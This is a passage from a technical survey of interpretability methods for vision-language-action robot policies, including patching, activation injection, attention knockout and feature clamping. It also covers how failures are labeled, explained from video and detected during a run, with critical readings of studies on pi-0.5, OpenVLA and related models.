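Activation patching needs a new pass for every layer and position. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from the clean run, the corrupted run and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how fast $\mathcal{M}$ would change with a very small change in each activation. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the two runs gives the estimate:

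$$E_\ell \approx (c_\ell - a_\ell) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{M}}{\partial a_\ell}$$

Here $c_\ell$ and $a_\ell$ are the layer's activations in the clean and the corrupted run. The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly with the activations. Suppose a single number $a$ sets the closing point and the measure is the squared error, $(a - 56)^2$. Changing $a$ from 50 to 56 lowers the measure from 36 to 0, so the true effect is −36. The slope at 50 is $2(50 - 56) = -12$, and multiplying it by the difference of 6 gives −72, twice the true effect. The estimate can also be far too small. If small changes around 50 don't affect the action expert's output but large ones do, the slope is zero and so is the estimate.

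Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured how far the two methods diverge. They took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks and altered the instructions by using synonyms, more general words, reversed directions (such as "right" for "left"), objects absent from the scene, or an empty text. They then patched the layers that generate the motion in pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They measured the error of the predicted motion relative to the demonstration.

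Empty instructions and especially reversed directions had strong effects on both models, while absent objects had comparatively little effect. In GR00T, the effects were largest in the early layers and rose and fell in a pattern that matches where the motion generator reads from the backbone. In pi-0.5, they were strongest in the first layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. Pi-0.5 was also more sensitive to changed verbs, and GR00T to changed nouns. Because the two models differ in many ways, Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link to the architecture as a hypothesis.

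These maps came from attribution patching, which Wulff and Cangelosi checked with activation patching on some of the layers. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 for GR00T but 0.089 for pi-0.5, indistinguishable from zero. With reversed directions, attribution patching predicted almost no effect in four of pi-0.5's layers (0.0002 to 0.0013), while activation patching found effects of about −0.05 to −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation in those layers. They maintain that the early layers matter most in both models, but an engineer who wants to identify a particular layer of pi-0.5 should use activation patching on it rather than rely on the attribution estimate.

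Even the exact effects show only that the instruction influences the motion. When the instruction is changed to "right", a policy that correctly goes right moves away from a demonstration that went left, but so does a policy that the new word merely confuses. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this and suggest rollouts as a next step. The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret. By their formula, a negative effect means the clean activation reduced the error, as a useful layer should. But they treat negative effects in late layers as a surprise and suggest other layers may be compensating for the damage.

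### Replaying activations through a whole rollout

Patching a single step may not change the outcome of a rollout, because the policy soon receives a new picture and can correct itself. *Activation injection* repeats the patch at every step. Grant and colleagues recorded a successful rollout of one task, A, and then ran the policy on another task, B, with B's scene and instruction. At each step $t$ they overwrote the activations of the chosen layers:

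$$h_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow h_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

In pi-0.5, they did this in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions that carry the chunk of commands. They reasoned that if these activations hold a general idea of the task, the arm should look for A's object in the new scene, and if they hold a fixed movement, the arm should repeat A's path. Their *override rate* is the share of cases in which the commands resemble a normal run of A more than a normal run of B, leaving out near-ties:

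| Model | Task B completed | Override rate without near-ties | Override rate with near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column compares hand velocities rather than commands. Near-ties were rare for GR00T, so its drop from 57.0% to 6.7% must come mainly from the change of measure or the smaller set of rollouts behind the second figure. Injection almost always stopped these models from doing task B, but the evidence that they did task A instead is strong only for pi-0.5 and, to a lesser degree, OpenVLA-OFT.

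Even for pi-0.5, the override rate is a generous measure, because it stays high when the arm makes task A's movements in a random order and so isn't performing A. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps of A, the rate in that experiment fell only from 100% to 87.0%.

#### Is the motion bound to coordinates?

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* concludes from these results that the policies learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to places in the workspace rather than to the objects in view. This would explain why moving an object by a few centimeters can make a policy fail.

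Grant and colleagues tested the idea on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a version of pi-0.5 that they had fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. They recorded the network's activations during two of the tasks, stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl, and injected the activations from each task while the arm was doing the other. The arm performed the injected task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It did so in none of 49 trials without injection and in one of 48 trials with random vectors of the same length. They then moved the object of the injected task 10 to 15 centimeters from its recorded place. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded place and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever block was there.

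But without injection, the same policy reached for the displaced object when given the matching instruction, so its normal computation adapts the movement to the picture, at least for these objects and distances. Injection removes this ability because it overwrites what the earlier layers computed from the current picture.

The choice of layers matters because the output stage converts the last layer's activations into motion, so overwriting them is close to replaying recorded commands. The researchers confirmed this in an appendix, where the injected network produced exactly the recorded action when they also reused the recorded run's random starting numbers. Replaying recorded commands moves the robot to the recorded place even if the policy that produced them had located the object perfectly. The trials show, unsurprisingly, that the last layers hold an almost finished movement, but they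 don't show how the policy chose it.

The appendices reply to several objections, but none of the replies fully rules out that the injected activations simply play back recorded commands. Injecting random vectors in the simulator gave an override rate of about 50%, as expected by chance, so the effect depends on the content of the activations. Replayed commands would also depend on their content, since random commands don't perform a task either. In another test, the researchers mixed recorded and current activations. Four of 35 rollouts followed task A when the mix was a quarter recorded, and 34 did when it was half recorded. The second result is harder to explain as playback, because the current image still contributed half of each activation. The researchers also acknowledge that the movement might be tied to the scene and not to the workspace. They could have tested this by shifting the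 entire scene.

A better test would intervene earlier, so that the later layers can still use the picture. For example, in a scene where the object has moved, researchers could add the backbone direction that restored a missing goal. If the arm still went to the old place, that would be evidence that the policy ties its goals to coordinates. For now, the best evidence of this comes from tests without injection, such as those in which Zhou and colleagues removed an object and the arm still reached for its usual place.

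#### Stalled arms and wrong reaches

Injecting into SmolVLA's action expert made the arm reach for wrong places, with an override rate of 78.6%. Injecting into the backbone tended to make the arm stall until time ran out, with an override rate of 25.6%. Grant and colleagues conclude that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert generates the motion. The diagnostic rule they derive for models with separate parts is that a confident movement to the wrong place suggests a problem in the action expert, while the lack of a committed movement suggests one in the backbone.

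This rule could easily mislead an engineer. If the backbone wrongly puts the rim of a bowl at 50 centimeters and the action expert moves the arm there, the arm reaches the wrong place without stalling, even though the action expert worked correctly. The stalls occurred when the researchers replaced the backbone's activations with those from a different task, a much larger disturbance than a six-centimeter error. When the researchers made small edits to the backbone of pi-0.5 to restore a goal, the arm completed the chosen task instead of stalling.

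#### Empty instructions

Grant and colleagues also ran the policies with an empty instruction, 500 times per suite for pi-0.5. That model's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO's Goal suite and from 91.0% to 31.6% on the Object suite. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of rollouts, while SmolVLA succeeded in none.

They then injected backbone activations from normal rollouts into rollouts with an empty instruction. With 50 rollouts per condition, this raised pi-0.5's success rate from 6% to 80% on the Goal suite and from 22% to 70% on the Object suite. They interpreted the recovery as evidence that visual context dominates the motion. However, the normal rollouts had the correct instruction, and the backbone processes words as well as images, so the injection may have worked by restoring the missing instruction.

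### Attention knockout

*Attention knockout* removes a path through the network and leaves the activations themselves alone. In each layer, attention computes a score for every pair of positions and converts the scores into weights. A knockout adds a mask $M$ to the scores:

$$\text{Attn} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right) V$$

Here $QK^\top/\sqrt{d}$ contains the scores, and $V$ contains the information passed from each position to the others. The mask is 0 for allowed pairs of positions and $-\infty$ for blocked pairs. The softmax gives blocked pairs zero weight and distributes the weight among the remaining positions.

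Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, applied such masks to all layers of pi-0.5 and OpenVLA, with 200 rollouts per suite. They separated the stage in which the network processes the image and the text from the stage in which it generates the motion:

| Blocked path | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5, nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| pi-0.5, from image to motion | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
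| pi-0.5, from text to motion | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| pi-0.5, between image and text | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| pi-0.5, between image and text, and from text to motion | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenVLA, nothing | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA, from image to motion | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenVLA, from text to motion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

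Pi-0.5 collapses if it can't read the image positions while generating the motion, but on three of the four suites it does just as well without the text positions. It may still be using the instruction on those suites, because the image positions probably pick up the instruction earlier and the action expert reads it from them. On the Goal suite, where the policy needs the instruction, blocking the exchange between image and text cuts success to 11.5%.

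Blocking the text positions did hurt pi-0.5 on the long tasks, but probably not because the model lost the instruction's words. When Shi and colleagues blocked only those words, success fell by 1.3 points on average over the four suites. Most of the loss on the long tasks must therefore come from the text's remaining positions, which hold a start marker and a line break.

OpenVLA collapses without the text positions, possibly because its commands depend on a summary of the image and instruction that accumulates there. The image comes first in its input and each position can read only earlier ones, so the text positions can gather information from the image. They also include the fixed wording around the instruction, such as "What action should the robot take". The collapse therefore doesn't show that OpenVLA follows instructions more closely.

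A location found in one architecture therefore may not carry over to another, so a manufacturer who switches architectures would have to repeat the diagnosis. The path from text to motion is almost dispensable in pi-0.5 on most suites but essential in OpenVLA. The vulnerable layers also differ. On the long tasks, blocking image access around the most vulnerable layer of pi-0.5 was enough to lower success to 4%, while OpenVLA had several broad vulnerable regions. Wulff and Cangelosi also found different layer patterns in pi-0.5 and GR00T, and the backbone edit that restored a goal in pi-0.5 did almost nothing in OpenVLA-OFT.

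### Clamping and scaling features

Engineers can also edit a single neuron or feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked with the small network inside each layer. Its output is a sum over neurons,

$$M_i = \sum_k c_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is a fixed vector and $c_k$ is how active neuron $k$ is. The researchers compared the fixed vectors with the model's vectors for words, which gave them neurons associated with speed or direction. They then *clamped* these neurons, holding $c_k$ at a chosen value during the rollout. This changed the arm's speed and how high it lifted objects, in OpenVLA and in pi-0-FAST, a version of pi-0 that outputs its commands as symbols. They also tested the method on a real UR5 arm.

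Such a result shows that an engineer can control speed through these neurons, but not that the network normally sets its speed this way. Swapping the carried 1 in a language model's sum also worked, but through a part that the model hardly needed.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for SAE features linked to events in the robot's movement. They first reduced the path of the hand to a few waypoints, joined by straight lines that stay close to the real path. They grouped the waypoints into recurring events, such as a grasp or a release, and ranked the features by how clearly their coefficients changed around those events. To test a feature, they multiplied its coefficient $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$ and added only the resulting difference to the activation:

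$$z_i' = \alpha z_i, \qquad h' = h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z)$$

$\text{Dec}$ converts the coefficients back into an activation. A factor of 0 removes the feature, 1 changes nothing, and larger factors amplify it. Adding only the difference preserves everything the SAE fails to reproduce, which the policy may need. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, an SAE captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but replacing the activations with its reconstruction lowered the success rate from 68% to zero.

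Removing one feature at a time had very different effects depending on where it was:

| Place of the removed feature | Success with no edit | Features linked to events | Randomly chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| pi-0.5, four backbone layers | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| pi-0.5, four action expert layers | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

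In OpenVLA, selecting features by their link to events helped to find important ones, because removing features chosen only for high average activity lowered success by less than five points. In pi-0.5's action expert, removing highly active features was just as destructive as removing those linked to events. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity rather than evidence of features for particular events. Removing the selected features also did nearly the same damage on other tasks in the suite. If removing almost any prominent feature of the action expert makes the rollout fail, the failure is weak evidence about what that feature does.

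Milder edits are more informative. Amplifying one feature in the action expert by a factor of 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimeters higher on one task, and amplifying another added 7.2 centimeters on a second task. All 50 of these rollouts succeeded, so success rates would not have revealed the change, even though how high an arm carries a bowl can matter to a person nearby. The first feature came from the random sample, so finding it didn't require the ranking by events.

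Jin and colleagues also scaled features on a real arm that had to approach red or yellow chips. In the last layer of the action expert, stronger suppression left the arm farther from the requested color. They kept the scaling factors within a narrow range because strong edits can trigger large and dangerous movements.

### From an intervention to the cause of a failure

An intervention can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation. Grant and colleagues measured how far injected activations lay from ordinary ones in layer 16 of pi-0.5's action expert, using a distance that accounts for normal variation in activations. Injected activations averaged 46.9 units from the center of the ordinary ones, compared with 18.0 for ordinary activations from new runs. Only 0.4% of them fell within the range that covers 95% of ordinary activations. The researchers point out that random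 vectors lie at least as far away and do not make the arm follow task A, so distance alone doesn't produce A's movement. However, it is still unknown whether the policy would ever reach such a state without intervention.

The knockouts of pi-0.5 on the long tasks show how much an unfamiliar internal state can affect the results. When the exchange between image and text was blocked, the success rate was 0.0%. When the path from text to motion was blocked as well, it rose to 71.5%. The second condition gives the action expert less information than the first, so missing information can't explain the failure in the first. More likely, text positions that lacked image information disrupted the action expert. A researcher who had run only the first condition might have concluded that long tasks depend entirely on combining image and text.

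Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two positions carry the rim's distance and the action expert can use either, removing one changes nothing, so an engineer who tests them one at a time might dismiss both. This may be why removing single features from pi-0.5's backbone had so little effect. Grant and colleagues also found that removing a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of their tests, depending on the model. Testing combinations would help, but an SAE with 2,048 features, the size Jin and colleagues used for the backbone, already has about 2.1 million pairs.

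A part can be necessary for success without having caused a given failure. If engineers block the path from image to motion, pi-0.5 will miss nearly every bowl, but that path may still have worked correctly in the 95 runs where the camera was turned and the gripper closed at 50 centimeters. Shi and colleagues likewise warn against equating failures under knockout with natural ones. In the terms of the ISO standards, a knockout resembles a fault, because it stops the network from computing the function that its weights define. A functional insufficiency lies in that function, so an engineer looking for one has to start from a run in which the intact network failed.

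## Assigning a cause to a single failed run

After an accident, an analyst has one failed run to explain, and results from many rollouts don't establish its cause. If 70% of a policy's missed grasps come from a wrong position estimate, the miss that hurt someone may be among the other 30%. Researchers have tried to explain single runs by watching the robot, giving the recording to another model, or reading the policy's activations while it fails.

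### Labels from watching the robot

An observer can score the steps of a task separately. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, did this with INT-ACT, a suite of 50 simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. They count a run as a correct intention if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object in any frame. They also record whether the gripper grasps that object and whether the robot completes the task. The averages over all task categories are:

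| Model | Correct intention | Right object grasped | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0, fine-tuned from the released model | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| pi-0, trained on one robot data set only | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

They report intention scores of 80 to 100% for most VLAs and call the drop from intention score to success rate the "intention-action gap". Some task categories scored far lower. In tasks that combined an indirect description with distracting objects, such as a request for rabbits' favorite vegetable with a toy bunny on the table, the first four models had intention scores between 38.9% and 55.6%.

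The intention score is also lenient. An arm gets credit even if it only passes the carrot on its way to something else, and the simplest scenes contain only the object to move and its destination. A gripper that closes three centimeters short of a bowl would probably count as a correct intention too, even if the network had placed the rim wrongly. The scores therefore show only that the arm went roughly to the right object, which is weaker than Fang, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models select the right action but fail to turn it into precise control. Another of their results suggests that intention and execution are less separate than this. When they changed only the destination, the rate of successful grasps on the same object shifted by up to 40%, which a weakness in hand control alone wouldn't explain.

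In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) labeled failures on a real, low-cost arm. They fine-tuned pi-0.5, SmolVLA, ACT and a VLA called Wall-X on 100 demonstrations per task, then ran each model 20 times on each of four tasks, such as packing snacks into a box. Of the 320 runs, 181 failed.

Yu and Qiu used four failure labels. *Grasp instability* means that the gripper didn't get or keep hold of the object, and a *repetition loop* is a repeated movement without progress. *State mismatch* means that the robot carried on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by transporting an object it had never grasped. *Precision misalignment* covers errors in fine positioning. They treat state mismatch as a semantic failure, and they calculate the rate of execution failures by averaging the rates for grasp instability and repetition loops.

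| Model | Failed runs out of 80 | Semantic failure | Execution failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 53 | 98.1% | 93.4% |
| SmolVLA | 54 | 70.4% | 93.5% |
| Wall-X | 39 | 61.5% | 100% |
| pi-0.5 | 35 | 45.7% | 91.4% |

Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution is the main source of failure. Their rules give each failed run one primary label, but the percentages add up to far more than 100, so most runs must have several. All 59 failed packing runs count as grasp instability, repetition loop and state mismatch at once. One would expect all three labels if the gripper misses a snack, moves to the box empty and tries again. The labels describe different moments of such a run but don't identify the original cause. Some unstable grasps may come from the arm rather than the policy, because its joints have play and its movements are hard to repeat exactly. The definition of state mismatch refers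 to an "incorrect internal assumption", but Yu and Qiu measured nothing inside the networks.

A label can depend on the wording of the instruction. For *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), one annotator labeled the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0.5 on 133 model-instruction pairs. If the arm takes the wrong object, the failure is a "perception failure" when the instruction names the object directly (the arm takes a can when asked for milk) and a "task misunderstanding" when the instruction uses a relative description like "the middle bowl". But Jiang and colleagues saw policies go for the wrong object because they largely ignored the new instruction, and this rule would label those runs perception failures too.

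When a model also outputs words, the observer can use them as another signal. *VLAN* (2026) scores separately whether the model names the right obstacle and whether its action succeeds.

### Explanations from video

A vision-language model can examine the recording in place of a person. In *ProTracer*, Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked such models whether a run had failed, what type of failure it was, why it happened and when it began. The short recordings average 12 seconds and the long ones 54 seconds. Their method, also called ProTracer, uses changes in the movement of the hand and gripper to pick out key frames. It converts the robot's position readings into short descriptions and gives them to Gemini 3.1 Pro with descriptions of those frames.

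| Model and recordings | Failure detected | Type correct | Score for the reason | Start correct within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, short | 95.8% | 49.5% | 54.3% | 27.8% |
| ProTracer, short | 99.3% | 72.9% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, long | 67.0% | 38.6% | 35.5% | 8.8% |
| ProTracer, long | 87.0% | 57.9% | 49.2% | 40.4% |

Another language model, GPT-5, scored the reasons. Position readings mattered most for finding the start of a failure, and images mattered most for finding its type. Without images, ProTracer identified the type in only 15.0% of the short recordings.

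Assigning a cause is harder in cluttered scenes. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026), four models sorted 200 simulated rollouts from each of three policies into success and four kinds of failure. No model averaged more than 52%, and the best result on any policy was 63.1%. The models often reported a contact and an attempted grasp in runs where the gripper had touched nothing. Guru and colleagues also caution that the judging model is separate from the policy, so its errors can't pinpoint the policy's errors.

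Training a model on failures helps it diagnose them. For *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) created more than 20,000 simulated runs in chemistry laboratories, many with deliberate errors. Their specialized model detected failures with 90.8% accuracy and identified the type with 73.2%, compared with 52.3% and 38.5% for GPT-5.4. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had caused the failures themselves, by shifting planned hand positions, changing the friction, or skipping steps. Their "perception failure" category includes wrong target positions, but they produced these errors by altering a planned sequence of movements, so no network had to misperceive anything.

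Many of these categories describe visible movement faults. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) has four: a hand in the wrong place, a weak grip, a forced opening and a late closing. In *RoboFAC* (2025), a benchmark that *KITE* (2026) also uses, the model must give a detailed cause, but it has to find that cause in the video.

Even a perfect video model would have this limit, because a label computed from the recording must be the same for any two policies that produce the same recording. In the example with the turned camera, a wrong estimate of the rim's position and a correct estimate that the action expert doesn't use can produce identical images, joint angles and commands, so both runs would get the same label.

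Finding when the failure began is still useful for looking inside the network. In one of Dong and colleagues' recordings, the gripper opened too early at 13.7 seconds, but the spill became visible only at 16.4 seconds. An engineer who examined the activations at the spill would be looking almost three seconds too late.

### Alarms during the run

Run-time failure detectors compute a score at every step from the commands, the policy's uncertainty or its activations, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Gu and colleagues showed in 2025, with their detector SAFE, that a VLA's activations contain information about whether the task is failing. Ahmed and colleagues point out that most such detectors reduce this information to a single number, so the alarm doesn't show what went wrong.

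The time of the alarm is also a poor guide to when the failure began. Dong and colleagues tested three detectors fitted only to successful runs, and the first alarm came within half a second of the annotated start in at most 1.7% of the failures. For a detector trained on annotated starts, the figure was 19.0%. ProTracer did much better on the same recordings, but it can use the whole run, including what happened after the failure began.

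### From an alarm to named features

Ahmed and colleagues designed MIND to raise an alarm and explain it using the same internal features. They fit the SAE to each position separately, so a feature active at an image patch stays distinct from one active where the network computes the next command. For OpenVLA, the SAE has 16,384 features, about 40 to 50 of which are active in any one vector.

A fixed rule then gives some of these features names. The researchers first list concepts that the simulator can label automatically. *State concepts* describe the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and *decision concepts* describe the coming command, such as "gripper closing next". Let $F_i$ be the vectors on which feature $i$ fires and $X_c$ the vectors on which concept $c$ is true. Precision and recall are

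$$P = \frac{|F_i \cap X_c|}{|F_i|}, \qquad R = \frac{|F_i \cap X_c|}{|X_c|}$$

Precision is how often the concept is true when the feature fires, and recall is how often the feature fires when the concept is true. A feature can be named after a concept only if the precision is at least 90%, the recall is at least 5% and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. For example, a feature that fires 200 times, 186 of them just before the gripper closes, has a precision of 93%. If the gripper is about to close in 1,000 vectors, the feature's recall is 18.6%, so it qualifies for the name "gripper closing next".

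The name must then pass the same thresholds on new runs. The feature must fire in at least five of these runs, with no more than half of its firings in any one run. In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features for decisions and 13 to 28 for states kept their names in runs from unseen starting positions. No single neuron passed for any concept, and neither did any feature from an untrained copy of the network.

Ahmed and colleagues used this evidence to reply to Swann and colleagues, who had found that most features are memorized. It shows that some features keep their meaning in new situations, including on a task left out of MIND's fit. But even 59 features are only about 0.4% of 16,384, which is consistent with Swann and colleagues' estimate that fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features are general. Other features may be general without matching any concept on the list, so the naming rule can't measure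 how common general features are.

Ahmed and colleagues checked whether the policy acts through a decision feature by clamping the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value throughout a rollout. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps that moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or adding random vectors barely changed the share.

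The alarm uses five numbers for each named feature: whether it is active now, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switched on and off. A linear model combines all these numbers $z_j$ into a score $s$. Because the model is linear, the difference from the score $\bar{s}$ of an average successful frame splits exactly into one term per number:

$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j (z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

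Here $w_j$ is the learned weight and $\bar{z}_j$ the average in successful runs. Adding the terms for all features with the same name gives that concept's contribution. The following invented example uses only one number per concept, the share of recent frames in which its feature was active:

| Concept | Weight | Successful average | Failed run | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
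| Gripper near the bowl | −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bowl grasped | −4 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

The score is 3.9 above average, and "bowl grasped" contributes most. But the missing grasp is the failure itself, not its cause. The split shows exactly why the monitor rated the run as a failure, but not why the run failed, because the monitor learned from frames recorded after failures had begun. A small language model turns the largest contributions and a record of the active concepts into a short written diagnosis.

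### An early decision or a misjudged bowl

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the method with a gripper that closes short of a bowl, either because the policy misjudged the bowl's position or because it decided to close too early. Their toy example has six features, with the values

$$g = (0.8,\ 0,\ 1.2,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.5)$$

In order, they stand for the arm approaching the bowl, the gripper being near it, the gripper closing next, the bowl being grasped, the bowl being lifted, and the arm going down next. The policy is about to close the gripper while the feature for "near the bowl" is at zero, so MIND reports an early decision to close. If the policy had mistaken the bowl for closer than it was, one would expect that feature to be active too:

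| Feature | Early decision to close | Misjudged position |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper near the bowl | Inactive | Active |
| Gripper closing next | Active | Active |
| Bowl grasped | Inactive | Inactive |

This tells us more than any label based on video, because the two cases can look identical from outside. But it relies on a feature being inactive, and the rule allows a feature to be inactive in up to 95% of the vectors where its concept is true, so the policy may still represent the gripper as near the bowl. As with a probe reading, the inactivity means little if the feature is often inactive in successful grasps too. The alarm score partly makes this comparison by subtracting the average for successes, but the written diagnosis treats an inactive feature as something the policy didn't represent.

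The clamp test supports this example only indirectly. Ahmed and colleagues clamped 14 hand-movement concepts in OpenVLA, but closing the gripper was not one of them. They also didn't clamp state features, so it is still unknown whether a policy uses its "near the bowl" feature to time the grasp.

The evidence behind an alarm can be mixed. For one real alarm in OpenVLA, raised 32 steps after the failure began, 30% of the evidence came from the decision to close the gripper and 13% from a forward movement. The largest part, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame. This inactivity indicates that the network was in an unusual state but does not identify what was unusual about it.

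### Steering in the wrong direction

In pi-0.5, the clamp moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping a feature named for movement toward +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features gave 48%. Clamping a feature associated with −x, whose precision was too low for it to be named, raised the +x share to 100% and lowered the task's success rate from 100% to zero.

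Ahmed and colleagues argue that the names are correct and that the inversion comes from how pi-0.5 encodes its decisions. They calculated the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation would push the action most strongly toward +x. Every direction that predicted a movement toward +x pointed partly against this gradient, including those from probes trained with labels. The same was true for moving down and for closing the gripper. The cosines were between −0.08 and −0.26, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means exactly opposite. These values are small, but two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of only about ±0.03.

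The action expert repeatedly corrects an unfinished movement, which may explain the inversion. A feature that tracks the unfinished movement would predict the final one well. If a clamp makes the unfinished movement appear to go too far toward +x, the next correction could go toward −x. On the real robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in the action expert's last pass copies the action it is producing, but they didn't test whether this causes the inversion.

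Even if a feature's name identifies the quantity through which the policy acts, a diagnosis also requires knowing the direction of the feature's effect. If the feature for "gripper closing next" pushes slightly against closing, its activity can predict that the gripper will close, but it can't be what makes it close. An engineer who suppressed it to prevent an early grasp might make the grasp more likely.

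### Detecting failures and explaining them

MIND detects failures very well in simulation. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ahmed and colleagues displaced and rotated the objects in four LIBERO tasks to make pi-0.5 fail more often. They then compared MIND with a monitor that uses the full activations:

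| pi-0.5, 77 failures and 88 successes | MIND | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Failures detected | 99% | 95% |
| False alarms in successful runs | 3% | 6% |
| Median delay after the failure began | 10 steps | 25 steps |

The difference in AUROC is well within the margin of error. MIND's advantage is that it does as well with features that have names.

On a real arm with a fine-tuned pi-0.5, the AUROC was 0.70 for placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups. The full activations gave 0.74 and 0.61, and all four margins of error include chance. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the recordings contain too little of each failure, because the operator stopped a failing run after about two seconds. To check this, they cut the OpenVLA data to the number of runs they had from the robot, and the AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. Other versions of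 the monitor reached 0.84 and 0.70 on the robot, but these were the best of several, so the scores are probably too high.

The diagnoses were much less accurate. In OpenVLA, the written diagnosis gave the right category for 15 of 48 failures. A simple rule applied to the same record was right for 16, so the language model brought no measurable improvement. For pi-0.5 in simulation, the category was right for a third of the detected failures. On the stove task, the diagnosis was right for three of the eight failures that the researchers could score, and the simple rule was right for four. The most common error on that task was confusing a lid that the hand had never grasped with one that it had failed to place. On the cup task, the diagnosis was right for four of ten failures, but only one or two of the eight successful runs were diagnosed as normal.

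Other checks gave better results, but they tested something different. In OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about grasp, hold, placing and motion matched MIND's record. This shows that the text follows the record, but not that the record contains the cause. Ahmed and colleagues say the categories were wrong because the concept list doesn't cover the phases that distinguish these failures.

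Video models also detect failures more reliably than they classify them, but MIND's gap is wider. A detector can use any difference between failing and successful runs, including consequences such as an empty gripper, while an explanation has to identify the difference that caused the failure. Even the categories in MIND's test describe outward events, such as a lid that was never grasped. Nobody has yet measured whether its internal diagnoses are right, for example whether the gripper closed early because of a premature decision rather than a wrong estimate of the bowl's position. To test that on a given run, an engineer could restore the state just before the grasp and delay only the decision to close. If the arm then reached the rim and grasped it, that would support the diagnosis.

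## Intermediate outputs as a substitute for separate stages

Ahmed and colleagues had to search a trained network for features they could name. A developer can avoid that search by training the policy to output something readable, such as "the gripper is above the rim, close it", before it outputs motion commands. When an arm misses a bowl, the log has an entry between the camera image and the commands, as a modular robot's log would. But the entry helps locate the failure only if the motion depends on it.

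### What the policies output and how they learn it

Ordinary demonstrations contain only pictures, instructions and commands, so developers have to add the intermediate output to the training data. For pi-0.5, people divided demonstrations into steps and labeled each one with a written subtask, such as "pick up the plate". At run time, the action expert receives the subtask as part of its input.

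Embodied chain-of-thought, a method from 2024, trains OpenVLA to write a *reasoning trace* before each command. The trace contains a plan, the current subtask, the direction of movement, the gripper's position in the image and boxes around objects. Other models generated the traces used for training. MolmoAct, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, outputs a coarse depth map, then draws the gripper's planned path on the camera image. A user can redraw the path before the arm moves. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, writes short thoughts in ordinary language between movements.

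Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models write what the car should do and why. A separate decoder then generates the trajectory from the image features and the activations of the written text, according to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The first version was Alpamayo R1. Nvidia gave its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, additional training by trial and error to make the trajectory match the text.

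In all these designs, the part that generates the motion can still use the image, which it needs because "pick up the plate" doesn't give the plate's exact position. But this access also allows the network to ignore the text.

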